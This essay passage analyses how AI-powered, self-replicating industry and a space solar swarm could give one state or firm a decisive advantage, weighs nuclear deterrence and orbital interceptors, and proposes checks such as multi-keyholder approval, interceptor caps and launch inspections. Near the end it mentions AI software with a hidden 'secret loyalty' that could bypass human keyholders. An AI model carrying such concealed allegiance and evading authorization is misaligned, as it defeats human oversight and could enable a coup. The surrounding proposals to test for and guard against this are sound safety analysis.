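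Even a single company might gain a decisive advantage. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of machinery, which doubles every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene. If the machinery doubled once a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years.

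Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could make its lead permanent. Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, describes three stages at which someone could take control of humanity's future. The first is on Earth, using AI or self-copying machines. The second is in the solar system, by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels around the Sun. The third is a race to other stars. Stone puts about 70 percent of the weight on the first stage, 30 percent on the second and almost none on the third.

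Stone expects the second stage to favor whoever starts first, because the panels would power the machines that make more panels. In one example, a company or country starts with $500 million, and a rival that notices four years later has to spend $40 billion to catch up. But nobody has built a factory that can copy itself in space. Any state that could build one would probably have similar factories on Earth. Its rivals might have them too, and would be unlikely to wait four years.

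### Would nuclear rivals allow it?

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. Rivals with nuclear weapons could threaten the leader's factories, and in the example above they would have nearly ten years to do so.

A threat by rivals to start an all-out nuclear war would be hard to believe, especially since they would be getting richer too. In the example, their output almost triples while their share of the total collapses. War might never look better to them than waiting. A threat to attack space industry would be easier to believe. Nearly everything bound for deep space first passes through low Earth orbit, and a nuclear explosion there could wreck satellites without killing many people on the ground. That threat would weaken once robots could build new equipment from asteroids.

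Economic growth alone would not remove the rivals' missiles, but it could eventually fund a system that might. Shortly before the tenth year, the leader's economy is 51 times the size of the rest of the world's. The leader could then afford to outspend its rivals 40 to 1, the cost ratio Livermore estimates for interceptors against anti-satellite missiles. Outgrowing the world may therefore be a slower way to gain the ability to launch a disarming attack, and rivals who understood this would have reason to act early.

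### Checks on control

| Check | What it would prevent | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or multinational control | One government using the system alone | The leading state and its partners, including rivals if they are to share it |
| Several people to authorize use | One leader or owner giving the order alone | The leading state's legislature, and probably its president |
| Limits on interceptor numbers | A fleet large enough to stop retaliation | At least the United States, Russia and China |
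| Inspection of payloads before launch | Nuclear weapons or interceptors disguised as other satellites | Every state with launch sites |

Sharing a system with rivals has a poor record. The Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control failed in 1946. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan offered to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. Allies could agree more easily, and they might help to expose a coup or refuse to join an attack. But China would have little reason to feel safer, since an alliance could disarm it just as a single country could.

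*Requiring several people to approve* an order is the easiest check to adopt because no foreign government has to consent. How well it works depends on who the approvers are. Suppose three of five keyholders must agree, and each has a 20 percent chance of going along with an illegal order. The order then has a 6 percent chance of going through, compared with 20 percent for a single keyholder. But if a leader has packed the group with loyalists, so that each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance rises to 94 percent, which is higher than with a single loyalist. Choosing some of the five from the courts and the opposition would help.

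There would be no time to consult keyholders before shooting at a missile, but they could still control slower decisions, such as whether to strike first, shoot down satellites or block another country's launches. Software with a secret loyalty could bypass them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent experts to test AI systems for such loyalties, and developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups.

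*Limits on interceptors* have a precedent in the ABM Treaty, which from 1974 allowed each side 100 on the ground. A limit on interceptors in orbit would have to be low to protect a rival that had already suffered a first strike. A fleet of 1,000 would have an average of four within reach of China's silos at Hami, which is too few to matter against a full salvo but enough to be useful against surviving missiles launched one at a time. A limit near 1,600, the American Physical Society panel's figure for reliably covering one solid-fuel missile, might be a workable compromise. It would give the United States some defense against North Korea, and China could still get past it by launching several missiles together. Washington would have to give up its larger plans for Golden Dome, and Beijing would have to trust that the limit would last longer than the ABM Treaty did.

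*Inspecting payloads* would make such a limit easier to enforce. The Soviet Union proposed international inspectors at launch sites in 1988. Radiation detectors could find many nuclear warheads, and a large rocket motor inside a supposed communications satellite would look suspicious. Inspectors would have to keep up with about three Falcon 9 launches a week, and governments would have to let foreigners near their spy satellites. Inspectors also could not stop an owner from sending new software to satellites that had passed inspection.
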